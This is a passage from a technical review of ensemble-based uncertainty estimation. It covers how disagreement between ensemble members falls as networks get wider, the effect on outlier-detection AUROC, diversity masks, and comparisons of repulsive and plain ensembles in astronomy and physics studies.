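| Width | Gap in mutual information | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
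|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4× | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32× | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap fell by almost half, but detection improved slightly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The Gaussian formula from Dern and colleagues shows an extreme case. With 100 training examples, going from 200 to 400 units raises D − N − 1 from 99 to 299, which reduces the variance at every input to about a third of its previous value and leaves the order unchanged. A fixed alarm threshold would stop working, so anyone who enlarges the networks has to reset it.

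Collapse can also harm detection. Kirsch reports that Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath found in 2024 that detection got significantly worse for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, but not for those trained on MNIST.

#### Recovering disagreement with a diversity term

Kirsch also tried to recover disagreement from a single trained network, the MNIST network at 64 times the basic width. He kept its weights fixed and trained ten masks, each of which defines a smaller network by selecting some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The loss favoured masks that differed from one another but whose networks still classified the training digits correctly.

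The diversity term restored disagreement among the ten smaller networks, giving them nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But when Kirsch scored images by entropy, the smaller networks detected clothing less well than the single network they came from, which was the simplest baseline. Kirsch suggests that the masks may have left out useful parts of the original network.

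He tried a simpler method on large pretrained ImageNet classifiers, which normally average their features over all regions of an image before predicting a class. He removed this step to get a separate prediction for each region, and treated these predictions as ensemble members. For the ResNets, dividing the image into 49 regions generally made uncertainty a better guide to which predictions were wrong, but worsened calibration. Temperature scaling helped the original networks more than the extracted ensembles. These tests used photographs of classes the networks were trained on, so they do not measure outlier detection.

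This work does not show that a diversity penalty can prevent the collapse. Kirsch's masks act only after training, and neither he nor Dern and colleagues trained an ensemble with a penalty. A direct test would be to train plain and penalised ensembles at several widths, on a task like CIFAR-10 where detection gets worse with size. The penalty would have to keep the AUROC from falling, since a method can raise mutual information without making it more useful. It would also have to avoid the accuracy losses that Abe and colleagues found when they rewarded disagreement in large networks.

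### Repulsive ensembles in astronomy and physics

Two 2026 studies from outside D'Angelo and Fortuin's group compare repulsive ensembles with plain ones. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* trained networks to tell real changes in the sky, such as supernovae, from artefacts in telescope images. Each ensemble had 50 members, and the repulsion acted on their predictions. The test set contained 4,820 detections of 306 objects, which people labelled by inspecting how the objects changed over time.

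The second study, the physics review by Haußmann and colleagues, used the two-moons dataset, an artificial dataset whose two classes of points form interlocking crescents. It removed the points in a central square from the training data. Each ensemble had ten small networks, and the experiment was repeated with ten seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations for this study. Lower values are better for ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood.

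| Test | Measure | Plain | Repulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope images | ECE | 0.0535 | 0.0511 |
| Telescope images | Negative log-likelihood | 0.314 | 0.308 |
| Telescope images | Brier score | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Two moons | ECE | 0.052 ± 0.019 | 0.041 ± 0.010 |
| Two moons | Brier score | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.057 ± 0.010 |

Repulsion slightly improved ECE in both studies, but neither shows that the improvement is more than chance. The astronomy study does not report how much results varied between training runs. Its ECE gain of 0.0024 is smaller than 0.004, the standard error of an accuracy of about 91% measured on 4,820 independent images. The comparison is more precise than this standard error suggests because both ensembles classified the same images, but many of the images show the same object and so are not independent.

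On the two-moons data, the difference in ECE is 0.011. Assuming the ten runs of each method are independent, its standard error is about 0.007, so the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference in Brier score is less than one standard error. Haußmann and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader coverage of the posterior, but they did not test this explanation.

The astronomy study also checked whether uncertainty was higher for images that should be harder to classify, which are those with a weaker signal or taken further in time from a supernova's peak brightness. Repulsion weakened both relationships. The rank correlation between uncertainty and signal strength changed from −0.290 to −0.271, and the correlation with time from peak brightness fell from 0.221 to 0.198.

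Methods that need less computation had better calibration in both studies. On the telescope images, Monte Carlo dropout with one network had an ECE of 0.0405, but a worse negative log-likelihood than either ensemble. Two networks trained together with dropout reached an ECE of 0.0375 and the best negative log-likelihood, 0.292. But they used a different training procedure, which discards examples with suspicious labels, so their lead may not come from how they measure uncertainty. On the two-moons data, a single Bayesian network with a simple approximation to the posterior had an ECE of 0.032, as low as that of the much slower Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

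Physicists have also used repulsive ensembles to approximate calculations of particle collisions, calibrate energy measurements in detectors and estimate cosmological parameters, according to Haußmann and colleagues. These applications show that the method is practical, but not that it works better than a plain ensemble.

Neither study reports an AUROC for inputs from another source, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gains in outlier detection that D'Angelo and Fortuin reported. The closest evidence is a regression experiment in the physics review that tested models beyond the range of their training data. The repulsive ensemble's prediction intervals no longer contained the true values as often as they should. The same was true of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and conformal prediction, which sets its interval widths from errors on held-out data. The experiment did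 not include a plain ensemble, so it doesn't show whether repulsion reduced the problem.
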